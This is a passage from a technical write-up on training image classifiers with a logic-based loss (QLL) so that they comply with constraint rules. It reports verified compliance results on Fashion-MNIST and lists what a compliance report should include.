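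On the clothing rule, QLL reached 97.4% verified compliance with p = 1 and 88.0% with p = 10, even though p = 1 is less hard and so further from the exact maximum. A close match to the original rule mattered less here than a gradient that depended on several conditions at once.

The result also depended heavily on the rule. On Fashion-MNIST, with the same range of pixel changes and the same rule used for training and testing, training with QLL gave a verified rate of 99.0% for the threshold rule but only 23.2% for the rule of keeping the true class highest.

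### What a compliance report should contain

A useful report lets the reader see what the system did under the original rule and how hard anyone looked for violations. It should include:

- the exact rule, its thresholds and the range of inputs checked
- the violation rate among cases where the rule applies, for each rule separately
- for trajectories, the share of complete runs that comply, with robustness beside it
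- for a search, the loss it followed and the number of steps and restarts
- for a verifier, the shares proved, disproved and undecided, with the time limit
- the variation between training runs
- accuracy or task success, compared with the same system trained without the rule.

Reporting the relaxed score on the same cases is also useful. It shows whether the model breaks the rule because training failed to satisfy the relaxation or because the relaxation doesn't represent the rule accurately.

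After training with QLL at p = 5 on the clothing rule, the verifier proved the rule for 87.2% of test images, found violations for 0.8% and did not finish for 12.0%. The test allowed pixel changes of up to 0.1 and 30 seconds per image. The proved share had a standard deviation of 12.3 points over five training runs. Accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 87.4% when trained without the rule.
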